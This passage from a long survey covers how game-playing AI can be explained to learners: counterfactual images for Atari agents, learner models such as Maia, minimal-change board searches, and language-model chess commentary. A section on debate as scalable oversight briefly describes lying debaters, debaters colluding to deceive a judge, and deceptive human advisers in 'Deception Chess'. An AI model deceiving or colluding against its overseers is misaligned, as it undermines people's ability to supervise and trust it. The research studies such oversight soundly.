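1. One network compresses the image into 16 numbers. Its training removes, as far as possible, anything that would reveal which action the agent prefers.
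2. A second network learns to rebuild the image from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
3. The software finds action probabilities that favour a different action, and the second network draws the image that goes with them.

In the third step, the software starts from the agent's activations in the original situation, in a compressed form *z*<sub>0</sub>, and looks for a nearby point *z*:

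$$\min_z \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that the agent prefers action } a' \text{ at } z$$

The minimisation keeps the change small, so that the new image should differ from the old one only in what matters to the choice.

Olson and colleagues tested the images on two agents for Space Invaders, in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal, and the other could not see its own ship. The two agents scored about equally, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching. Sixty people guessed which agent was faulty. They then studied 20 altered images with the changes highlighted, looked at a summary of their own answers about the images, and guessed again.

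With the generated images, the share who found the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 per cent, and 60 per cent worked out that it could not see the ship, which nobody had done from the videos. The other 30 participants saw real frames instead. The software searched 25 million frames for the closest match in which the agent acted differently. Among these participants, the share who found the faulty agent fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though this could be chance. Even with so many frames, the closest match often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.

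Huber and colleagues later tested Olson's images by feeding them back to five agents, which chose the intended action only 17 to 28 per cent of the time. The minimisation guarantees the new action for the point *z*, but not for the image that the second network then generates.

So most of these images were probably wrong about what the agent would do, yet they helped people find the fault. Huber and colleagues suggest that this worked because the software doesn't change whatever the agent ignores. The faulty agent's ship stayed in place in every image, and participants could notice this without learning anything reliable about the agent's individual choices. The researchers had also used a setting for the faulty agent that made the other changes more visible, which may have made the motionless ship stand out.

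Huber and colleagues treated the task as image translation, training a network to turn images in which the agent goes left into images in which it goes right, much as other networks turn photographs of horses into zebras. The agent took the intended action on 46 to 70 per cent of the new images. The researchers then asked 81 people to identify the object that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents. People who saw only the original situations got 0.8 of the three right on average, compared with 1.18 for those who also saw images made by Olson's method and 1.65 for those who also saw images made by Huber's network.

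### Impossible situations and unusual outcomes

In one of Olson's examples, from a submarine game, the altered image contains two copies of the player's submarine. The game never has two, so the software had not encountered this before. An agent may still respond to such an image, but its response is poor evidence of how it chooses in a real game.

Huber and colleagues' test had a less visible problem of this kind. Their agents receive the last four frames of the game so that they can detect movement. The software draws only one new frame, so the researchers copied it four times, which shows the agent a game in which nothing moves. This may explain some of the failures.

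*RACCER* (2023) describes a method that favours changed situations the agent could reach from its present one. In a comparison with Huber's method, people who saw RACCER's examples predicted an agent's actions with 76 per cent accuracy. Such methods are still far from being usable for Go. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied changed situations to trained agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

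Board games avoid much of the difficulty because software can remove a stone without redrawing anything. A careless change can still produce an illegal chess position, such as one with the two kings side by side. Even a legal position may be one that no sensible game would reach.

Whether a changed position could occur in a real game matters more for some questions than for others. The missing stone in the ladder lesson shows why the ladder failed even if no real game could have led to that position, because the rules still apply and anyone can play it out. It is less useful for explaining why a program avoided the ladder. The program's network has learned from games that make sense, and its response to a strange arrangement may have little to do with its usual choices.

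Showing what happens after another action carries a different risk, because the result may be a fluke. Suppose a lane change causes a crash in one run out of ten. A single video will usually show a safe outcome, and even five videos have only a 41 per cent chance of including a crash. The frog that seemed indecisive and the car that happened to stay in the bottom lane misled people in the same way.

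Chess and Go involve no random events, but a single line shown after a tempting move still covers only one of the opponent's possible replies. Showing each side's most likely behaviour separately can also mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) points out that when agents work in a team, the most likely plan for each agent may not belong to the most likely plan for the team. In a study, 20 participants answered questions about coordination better when they saw a summary of the agents' joint behaviour.

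### Search statistics and unhappy stones

In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) generate explanations by inserting statistics from the search into ready-made sentences. They work with Ludii, a system that includes more than 1,400 games. Because a little-known game may have no expert to consult, they use only statistics that the search can collect in any game.

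Some of these statistics could help a student. In Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece to the far edge, the program chose a move that it rated 13 percentage points above any other. Three other moves had much better average results across all the positions in the search, but the chosen move had by far the best record as a reply to the opponent's previous move. The student can infer that the move is good as a reply to that move rather than in general. A teacher could make the same point without words by changing the opponent's last move.

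Another example, from the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, is much less helpful. The program chose a move with an estimated 55 per cent chance of winning, and reported that 95 other moves had a better chance. The best of them was 45 points higher, a certain win by the program's estimate. It also classed 84 moves as likely defeats.

These figures are probably artefacts of the search. It ran 4,671 simulations over 221 possible moves, and 1,111 of them went to the chosen move. Many of the others must have had very few, and a move whose only simulated game was a win scores 100 per cent. The program correctly reported that another statistic had influenced its choice. This is reasonable as a faithful explanation, but a beginner who believed it would think there were dozens of better moves. AutoGo's teacher mode has a display of how deeply the search explored each top move, which would at least warn the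 user about figures like these.

Kowalski and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept and did not test it on players. They suggest extending it to detect zugzwang, which Walter Browne used to win with his queen. The program would do this by comparing a position's evaluation before and after a pass.

AI Sensei, a service that reviews Go games, explains some mistakes without sentences, by drawing faces on the stones. In its example, Black's 19th move lets a black stone on the second line die, so that stone gets a very sad face. Several white stones get pleased faces because they are now much stronger than they would have been after the correct move.

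Unlike a principal variation, the faces show which stones the mistake affected. A drop in the winning chance could come from anywhere on the board, and a beginner watching a long continuation may not realise that the second-line stone is the issue. A program could probably work out the faces by comparing KataGo's predictions of who will own each point after each of the two moves.

The student still has to find out how the stone dies. A beginner would have most of a teacher's demonstration if the program also showed the moves that kill the stone, then the correct move and White's failed attempt to kill the stone after it. AI Sensei calls the faces a first step and gives no evidence of how well they work.

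### What the studies measured

Participants in all these studies were learning about agents. Some chose the better of two agents or found the faulty one, and others identified an agent's goal or predicted its next action. None of these tasks required them to play well themselves. A person can correctly report that a Pacman agent goes after the power pills and still be unable to reach one without being caught.

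Huber and colleagues' images helped people to identify each agent's priorities, but not to choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. The researchers think this choice requires knowledge of the game. Many people assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, but in Pacman an aggressive agent can score many points by eating ghosts.

Confidence and satisfaction were poor guides to how much people had learned. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary do not know what it has left out. In the first COViz study, the summary-only group had the lowest accuracy and the highest satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In the second COViz study, 53 per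 cent of participants ranked the combined explanation last, although it produced the most correct answers.

*ACTER* (2024) comes closer to testing whether demonstrations teach people to act. Its software starts from a failure and finds earlier actions that the agent could have changed to prevent it, much as a Go teacher reviews a doubtful move. In the user study, some people saw which action to change and what to replace it with, while others saw only which action to change. Seeing the replacement did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failure.

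The paper's explanation is that participants had to follow long chains of events and connect several actions with the final outcome. The Go student in the ladder lesson had an easier task, because each attempted escape from the net failed within a few moves.

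## Choosing the lines that a particular learner needs

COViz showed the agent's second-best action, but a Go or chess student usually needs to see what is wrong with the move they wanted to play. A program could probably show this using parts that researchers have already published. The table sets out a proposed design for such a wordless teacher.

| Step | What the program does | Evidence so far |
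|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets the learner choose a move | The AlphaZero study began this way with four grandmasters |
| 2 | Predicts which inferior moves tempt this learner, and how the learner would continue | Tests on recorded games |
| 3 | Plays the refutation | Strong programs do this well, but the effect on learning is uncertain |
| 4 | Searches for the smallest legal change that makes the tempting move right | Tests of altered images in video games |
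| 5 | Shows the two positions side by side | Tests in video games, with the changes highlighted |
| 6 | Lets the learner choose a move in a new position | The AlphaZero study ended this way |

### Predicting the tempting move

Once the learner has moved, the program no longer has to predict that move. It still needs a learner model to find positions where the learner is likely to go wrong, and to guess what the learner meant to play next.

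A weakened version of a strong program is a poor model of a learner. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared human moves from the chess site Lichess with those chosen by versions of Stockfish limited to searching between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead. These versions matched 33 to 41 per cent of the human moves. The strongest version best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Limiting the search makes Stockfish play worse without making its mistakes resemble those of people.

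The researchers' own program, Maia, has a network like AlphaZero's, but they trained it on human games to predict the move a person played, good or bad. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games, one for every band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess was 1525. Maia predicts without search, because even a little search made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

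On about 500,000 test positions per band, each version of Maia at its best predicted 51 to 53 per cent of moves correctly, usually for players slightly stronger than those it had learned from. The best version of Lc0 reached 46 per cent. Perfect accuracy is impossible, since players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Maia predicted good moves better than mistakes, but a teacher mostly needs to predict mistakes.

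McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. A program could use the network to find positions for a lesson, but the network doesn't predict which blunder the player will make.

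Newer models predict human moves more accurately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in 884,049 positions from fast online games. On the same positions, the original Maia scored 51.6 per cent, its successor Maia-2 scored 52.0, and Allie, the program from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), scored 55.9. Allie also models how long people think, which could help a teacher, because a long pause may mean the learner was unsure.

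The program could combine a learner model with a strong program's evaluation to choose what to teach. A simple score for an inferior move *m* would be

$$P_{\text{learner}}(m) \times \bigl(V(\text{best move}) - V(m)\bigr)$$

where *P* is the probability that the learner plays the move and *V* is the chance of winning after it. Suppose that 45 per cent of players at the learner's level choose a move that costs 12 percentage points, and 2 per cent choose one that costs 60. The first move scores 5.4 and the second 1.2, so the lesson should be about the first. A score based on the worst available move would have picked the second.

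The program could also compare the model's predictions for different skill levels. If the model predicts that players at the learner's rating will play a bad move but players rated 200 points higher will not, the learner may be ready to understand why it fails. This works only if predictions change sensibly from one level to the next, which *Maia-2* (2024) tests for a single network that covers all levels. Monroe and colleagues also name teaching as a use for Maia-3, but they measured its predictions and did not test lessons that used them.

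A player's rating is still a poor guide to what that player misunderstands. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to an individual improved its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. In Go, KataGo's network trained on human games could do the same job as Maia.

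All these models predict a learner's moves but not the beliefs behind them. One learner may capture a pawn because it looks free, and another because they have seen the reply but misjudged the position after it. These two learners need different refutations, so the program should let the learner continue the line for as long as they have a plan. If they stop, the model can supply the most likely next move. The strong program plays the other side throughout.

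### A pawn on h6

Schut and colleagues analysed a pair of positions that shows what the fourth step should look for. In one of their AlphaZero puzzles, the grandmaster who worked on it chose the natural move, bringing White's bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then moves the bishop to e3.

White and Black have each used an extra move. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's h-pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

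In one line that AlphaZero examined, Black castles, White captures a knight on d4, Black recaptures with a pawn, and White's queen takes that pawn. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen. White captures the knight, giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost if it is still on h7.

A learner who saw only the successful sacrifice could credit any of eleven half-moves or any piece on the board. A learner who saw the pair could tell that the pawn must account for the different result, because everything else is the same. The learner could also see why the bishop went to g5 first, a move that looks like a waste of time when the successful line is shown alone.

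The pair of positions does not show what the pawn does, though. Schut and colleagues explain that the pawn makes Black's king vulnerable. To see this on the board, the learner would need to watch White's attack succeed in one position and fail in the other. White has just given up a queen in both positions, so without those two continuations the learner would have to rely on the program's evaluation to know who is winning.

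The grandmaster understood the value of provoking the pawn to h6 by studying AlphaZero's main line, in which the sacrifice never happens. The grandmaster gave other reasons for it. Black's later pawn advance to f5 becomes less effective, and the pawn on h6 gives White a target for an advance to g5. A weaker player might not find either reason, and the pair of lines would not show them. The pair was also part of the researchers' own analysis of the puzzle, not part of the lesson, so the grandmasters' scores are not evidence of how well it teaches.

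### Searching for the smallest change

To find such pairs automatically, the program would look for a new position *s*′ that solves

$$\min_{s'} d(s, s') \quad \text{such that } m \text{ is the best move at } s'$$

Here *s* is the original position, *m* is the tempting move, and *d* counts the pieces or stones that differ. Olson and colleagues used a condition of the same form for video games, but a board game program can check every candidate directly.

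In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, so there are at most 722 ways to change one point. Checking them all at 500 visits each takes 361,000 visits, which KataGo can do in a few minutes on a powerful home computer. There are up to 259,920 ways to change two points, and checking them all would take more than half a day.

Most changes that pass this test would teach nothing. If the program removes the opponent's queen, the tempting move may become the best one, but so many other moves now win that the learner cannot tell what mattered. The program should therefore reject changes that greatly alter the values of the learner's other moves, and prefer those that leave the original refutation legal but no longer effective. The h6 pair has another advantage. Both positions can arise in the same game, so the program is more likely to evaluate them correctly.

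The search could also find errors in the program instead of lessons. Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that AlphaZero may be vulnerable to small changes designed to mislead it, and KataGo misjudges rings of stones. Looking through hundreds of altered positions for one where a bad move gets a high evaluation can easily find such a weakness. The result should be checked with a longer search, or with a second program of a different design, before the learner sees it.

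For the final test, the program needs a position that an untaught player would usually get wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the lesson worked, and that a learner who understood it would find the right move 90 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of untaught players would also find it, a correct answer raises the probability that the lesson worked from 50 to 75 per cent. If only 5 per cent of them would find it, the probability rises to about 95 per cent. Maia can estimate in advance what percentage of untaught players would find the move. The program should also include positions where the new idea fails, as the teacher did in the ladder lesson.

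### Letting two programs choose the line

A program could also get its lines from a contest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such contests to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements. Each system plays only to win, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

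Their comparison with Go needs no verbal statements. A novice cannot judge a move that AlphaZero recommends, but a second copy of AlphaZero can play a countermove, the first copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score.

A full proof that a move wins has the form

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

In words, the first player has a move *x*<sub>0</sub>, then an answer *x*<sub>2</sub> to every reply *x*<sub>1</sub>, and so on, until the judge *H* checks the outcome for the original question *q*. In a debate, the opponent picks only one reply at each turn and has a strong incentive to pick one that works. If the first player still wins, that single path through the tree gives the judge some evidence about all the replies the opponent passed over.

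Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, a limited judge could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

A bad move can look good when the opponent misses the refutation, and two copies of the same program are likely to miss the same refutations. In one of KataGo's ring positions, both copies would probably evaluate the ring as safe, and neither would try to capture it.

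Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else of the image. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 74.4 per cent of the time, and this rose to 88.9 per cent if the lying one had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. A debate about a chess move would benefit from the same rule, so that a program defending the learner's move as an attack on the king could not switch to defending it as a way to win a pawn.

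The best line for a debate may be the wrong one for a learner. The program defending the tempting move would look for the strongest follow-up to it, which may be unrelated to the learner's plan. If both programs find that the learner's plan fails, neither has a reason to show it. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about arguments in words, which may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They also note that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

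An explanation could use both the learner model and the contest. First the learner plays out the plan and sees it fail, which answers the learner's question. Then a strong program takes over the learner's side just after the tempting move and tries to save the position. If the program fails too, that is evidence that the move itself is bad.

### Tests of debate and advice

Debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out. Another objection is that the original theory can require the honest side to simulate an astronomical number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side can win with far less computation.

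Most of the recent tests involve language models and arguments in words. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weak models judged the answers of stronger ones. On one group of tasks, the judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but only about as accurate as when they answered alone. When the adviser chose to defend a wrong answer, judges did much worse than with a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier results in which debate was the best of four supervision methods, though all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

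*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is closer to teaching, because some of the judges were people. They benefited more from debate when they were less confident. If this is also true of board games, a learner who is sure of a tempting move will be the hardest to convince.

Chess provides a smaller and much less formal test. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) suggests giving a player advice from a friendly program and a hostile one without revealing which is which. Since perfect play can look bizarre, the friendly program would sometimes have to choose moves that are strong and also look strong to the player.

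*Deception Chess* describes a game of this kind with human advisers. An amateur with an estimated rating of 800 to 900 played against a chess program, with advice from three players rated about 1500 to 1600, two of whom secretly wanted the amateur to lose. The amateur won, and found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones, but was 70 per cent confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser.

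In the first game, a deceiver invented a danger to the queen to discredit one of the honest adviser's suggestions, and the danger turned out to be real. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn move that led to a simple win, but the amateur rejected it because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. In a second game, a newcomer to chess took the deceivers' advice at a critical moment and lost. Two games prove very little, and these advisers could argue in words, but a wordless teacher would also face the problem that a learner may distrust a correct move because they would never have played it.

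### What this teacher would miss

Some moves matter only because of a plan that takes dozens of moves to carry out. Liu Zhongfu's decisive stone, for example, became useful only 20 moves later. The program could show all 20 moves and then show that the plan fails without the stone, but a learner would have to connect a change at the start with a result much later. People watching simulated agents had trouble with chains of events like this even when they saw which action to replace.

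For many good moves, no line clearly refutes the alternatives. AlphaZero rates its main line after the bishop goes to g5 as only slightly better for White, and the grandmaster's bishop move was reasonable. The difference between two such moves may appear only as a small change in results over many continuations. If one move wins 51 per cent of games and another 49 per cent, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 5,000 games with each, so nobody could learn the difference by watching lines.

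Irving and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for arguments that combine many weak points. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. A game program could likewise put a number beside each line. But Irving and colleagues expect people to find such arguments hard to judge, and game programs already display roughly this kind of column of small numbers.

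The lesson also would not explain why the program chose its move. Its lines answer the learner's mistakes, so a lesson that suits the learner better may have less to do with the program's own calculation. KataGo hardly examined the alternatives to Q5, so a good lesson about one of them would consist almost entirely of lines that did not affect the choice.

Changing the position comes closer to showing the program's reason, because the program can run its normal search on both versions to see whether its choice changes. If AlphaZero stopped playing the bishop to g5 when Black could no longer advance the pawn to h6, its choice would depend on that pawn move being available. But this could be because the search found the queen sacrifice, because the network had learned that such pawns are weak, or for a reason chess players have no name for.

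## What words add to lines and examples

Words can state directly what a set of examples has in common. In take-away, a student who hears "leave a multiple of four" knows what to do with a pile of 22 counters, or 1,001, even if nobody has demonstrated either. The 243 games in which the program moves first from 21 follow that rule, but they fit a second rule just as well, so a student who sees only the games has to guess between the two.

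People may not learn more from a stated rule than from lines and examples. They may forget part of the rule, or find applying it harder than solving the problem without it.

### Michie's test of a teacher

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes three grades of machine learning that Donald Michie, who worked with Roycroft on the two bishops, proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbols. Michie wanted machines to reach the third grade, ultra-strong learning, in which the machine also teaches a person what it has written down, and the person then does better than someone who has studied only the data.

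AlphaZero is a weak learner on this scale because it does not put what it learns in writing. The lesson for the four grandmasters was an attempt to reach the third grade without the second, but without a control group, the results could not establish that it met the third grade's test.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, wrote the test as a subtraction:

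$$E_{\text{ex}} = C_{\text{ex}} - C$$

*C* is the average score on new problems of people who studied only the examples, and *C*<sub>ex</sub> is the average score of people who studied an explanation of what the machine had learned from them. The explanation helped if *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C* is positive and did harm if it is negative, however convincing the explanation sounds. This matters more now that language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

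### A rule that one student found

Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. Their 43 participants were cognitive science undergraduates who knew Prolog, a programming language built from logical rules. The students read a list of facts from a made-up branch of chemistry and a few positive and negative test results. The results were for a property called "exothermic", which was the relation "grandparent" under another name. A learning program called Metagol had found the rule from the same results.

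Twenty-two students first tried to find the rule themselves. Thirteen wrote down a rule, but only one got it right. Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions that required the rule. After seeing Metagol's rule, the same students averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Practice could explain some of that rise, but a second group of 21 students, who did an unrelated task before they saw the rule, still averaged 4.33.

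The rule clearly helped these students answer the questions, but the experiment compared it only with a small set of examples, which no teacher had chosen to rule out likely mistakes. Many of the students' own rules were too narrow or too broad, and a well-chosen next example can correct such mistakes. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the rule would compare with something like the ladder lesson.

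In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short Prolog programs that defined family relations without naming them. Students who recognised one of the programs as "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, against 3.08 for those who gave it a wrong name. But prompting students to think of a name before they answered did not improve their answers, so finding the right word may be more a sign of understanding than a way to reach it.

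### When an explanation does harm

Ai and colleagues moved the test to a game, starting with noughts and crosses. They tested university students, middle-school pupils and people recruited online, but found no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

The Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands are the three rows of noughts and crosses and the resources are the other five winning lines, so the game is the same but hardly anyone recognises it.

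A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks on a winning line whose third place is empty.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online whose first test scores were neither very high nor very low. The researchers split them at random into two groups of 29. Both groups practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time, then finding out which was right. One group also saw an explanation, in text and pictures of the board, of why the right move worked and what was wrong with the moves that followed the other one. Everyone then took a second test with rotated and reflected versions of the original positions.

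| Position | MIPlain's rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Helped (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, and have a two-move win left | Did harm (p = 0.005) |

The p-values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. The evidence for the harm is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

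Ai and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window". The rule it gives must be short enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than working out the answer without it. The rule for winning in one move fails the second condition, because a player can simply look for a line to complete.

For the first condition they count how many rules of a given length a learner might have to choose between:

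$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here *n* is the number of clauses, or separate if-then statements, in the rule. There are *m* = 4 templates for a clause, *p* = 2 basic ideas to fill them with, and at most *j* = 2 conditions per clause, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, so it is one of 34 billion possible rules.

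When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group rarely wrote the equivalent of more than about two clauses, and a small group of students about four. Ai and colleagues took these as the limits of what each group could learn. These limits are consistent with the harm seven clauses caused, but they come from the same participants, so the window still needs to be tested on other people and other games.

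The harm probably came from half-learned rules. Someone who remembers only "make one pair" from the third rule may make the wrong pair instead of looking ahead, as a player with no rule would have done. The student who learned the four-minus rule from 243 games had the same problem without any verbal explanation.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the pictures, because no group saw the explained positions without the text. A teacher could show the two-move rule on the board alone. After a move that makes two pairs, the opponent can block only one, and the player wins with the other. A second position, changed so that the opponent already has a pair and wins first, would show why the rule has its second half.

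People may also have used the words without being able to repeat them. In a subgroup who had seen explanations, only 2 of 37 written answers about two-move wins gave the rule clearly, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had practised without explanations. The researchers asked mostly about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over, which will have lowered both figures. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a follow-up on the order of lessons, again raises the possibility that teaching can hinder people on complex tasks and lead them to use more laborious methods.

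### The learner's own words

Everyone who got explanations in the Island Game got the same ones, whatever they had misunderstood. Learners can also explain their thinking to the teacher. A student who says "I took the pawn because it was free" has told the teacher which belief to correct, and a model that predicts only moves can't provide that information.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied 250 people who solved a puzzle in Connect Four or Othello with a chat assistant and then similar puzzles alone. The researchers always gave the assistant the best next move, but the participants decided what to ask it. People who thought aloud tended to play better on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who asked for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). Later play also tended to be better when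 the assistant explained the position (0.23) and worse when it gave the next move (−0.24).

These correlations don't show that talking helped, because people who understand a position better may have more to say about it. Still, the last figure is a reason to be cautious about programs that mark their best move as soon as a position appears on the screen.

### QUEEN turns lines into paragraphs

Language models write fluently about chess, but most of them play it much worse than a chess network does. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues published QUEEN, a system that combines a small language model with an Lc0 chess network. New connections feed the network's activations to the language model as it writes. The researchers first trained these connections on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack a square after a given series of moves.

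OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol then supplied sample explanations for QUEEN to imitate. At that stage, the system wrote fluently but recommended poor and even illegal moves. Seven rounds of further training improved it, each built on the same procedure:

1. The system explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It writes a separate explanation of the position after each of them.
3. If one of these recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position.
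4. Another language model merges the three into one account of why the best move is best and what is wrong with the others.
5. Stockfish compares the moves in the merged account with those in the original. If the merged account holds up, QUEEN trains on it.

Ken Thompson's endgame program worked out each position's number from the numbers one move later. QUEEN's training does much the same with paragraphs.

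QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess. Each estimate comes from 32 games and has a standard error of roughly 60 points, so QUEEN may or may not be as strong as a typical grandmaster.

A rating measures the moves, not the explanations. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the explanations in two other ways, first by checking the lines for mistakes. QUEEN's principal variations contained no mistake in 68.8 per cent of 1,000 puzzles and 66.6 per cent of 1,000 ordinary positions. This was slightly better than any other system they tested, but about a third of the lines a student would see contain a serious error by one side.

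Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of alternatives and variations, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's own explanations, and 4.45 for fluency, against 4.99. It scored 2.76, against 3.61, for its use of chess concepts, which covers whether a pin is really a pin and whether a move does what the text claims. GPT-5.6 Sol was grading its own explanations alongside QUEEN's, and it had also written the samples that QUEEN learned from. They report no test with human readers.

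The mark for concepts is probably low because nothing in the procedure checks the words, although Stockfish can reject a paragraph with a bad move in it. If QUEEN describes a nonexistent fork in one round, the merged account can repeat it in the next.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, give a reason to distrust language models' ratings of explanations. They taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. Some participants read explanations written by language models, some read short ones by experts, and some had only the examples. Three language models had rated machine-written explanations above hand-written templates from earlier studies. Yet people who read the machine-written explanations did no better than those who had only the examples, while the experts' short explanations helped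 participants who started out stronger. Some of the highly rated explanations also contained a critical error, which the researchers had to weed out by hand.

One of QUEEN's sample explanations shows what its words can add. Black promotes a pawn with check, White's king captures the new queen, and Black's king captures a rook. Most of the prose narrates these moves, which a student could easily follow on a board. But the explanation also states that Black will later win both of White's passed pawns and be left with a rook and a pawn against a bare king. A student who knows that aim can choose a move even if White does something unexpected. The chess experts who studied 71 moves of perfect play had no such help. However, the student has to take the claim on trust, because no line demonstrates it.

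Putting a network's information into words can also lose some of it. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a similar system. One gave the language model a chess network's activations, and the other gave it only a text summary. The first version did better on all six tasks, including game commentary and predicting human moves, and the gap grew during training. The researchers call this loss of information "verbalization debt". However, their summary was a list of top moves with probabilities and evaluations, much like the display that KataGo's users see. The experiment shows how much such a list leaves out, and a good description in words might leave out less.

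### Naming an idea or an accident

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, tests true-or-false properties, which they call motifs. They score a motif on how well it generalises, not on how readable it is.

For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish plays on from its best move and from a weaker one. The continuations from the best move supply positions where the advantage has survived, and those from the weaker move supply positions where it is gone. A third set consists of near misses, which begin with the best move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. The language model sees four positions from each of the first two sets and produces a motif. The motif is then used to sort 24 new positions, eight of each kind, and its score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

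When Press and Golubev simply asked language models for general chess ideas, many of the answers described incidental details of one board. Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, proposed a motif that required a white queen on d1 and a black one on a5. The motif separated the examples but also held in every near miss, so it scored zero. CIGOL, the early rule-learning program, made the same kind of error with its rook on h1.

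BinProp first has the language model build a stock of motifs. The model proposes one motif at a time for 100 rounds, and software checks each one against 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. The software keeps a motif if the gap between the two percentages is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't largely repeat a better one. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks motifs that have a large gap and fit the continuations of that move.

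| Language model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, with BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, with BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

All eight language models in the study improved, and the worst chess score with BinProp was marginally higher than the best score without it.

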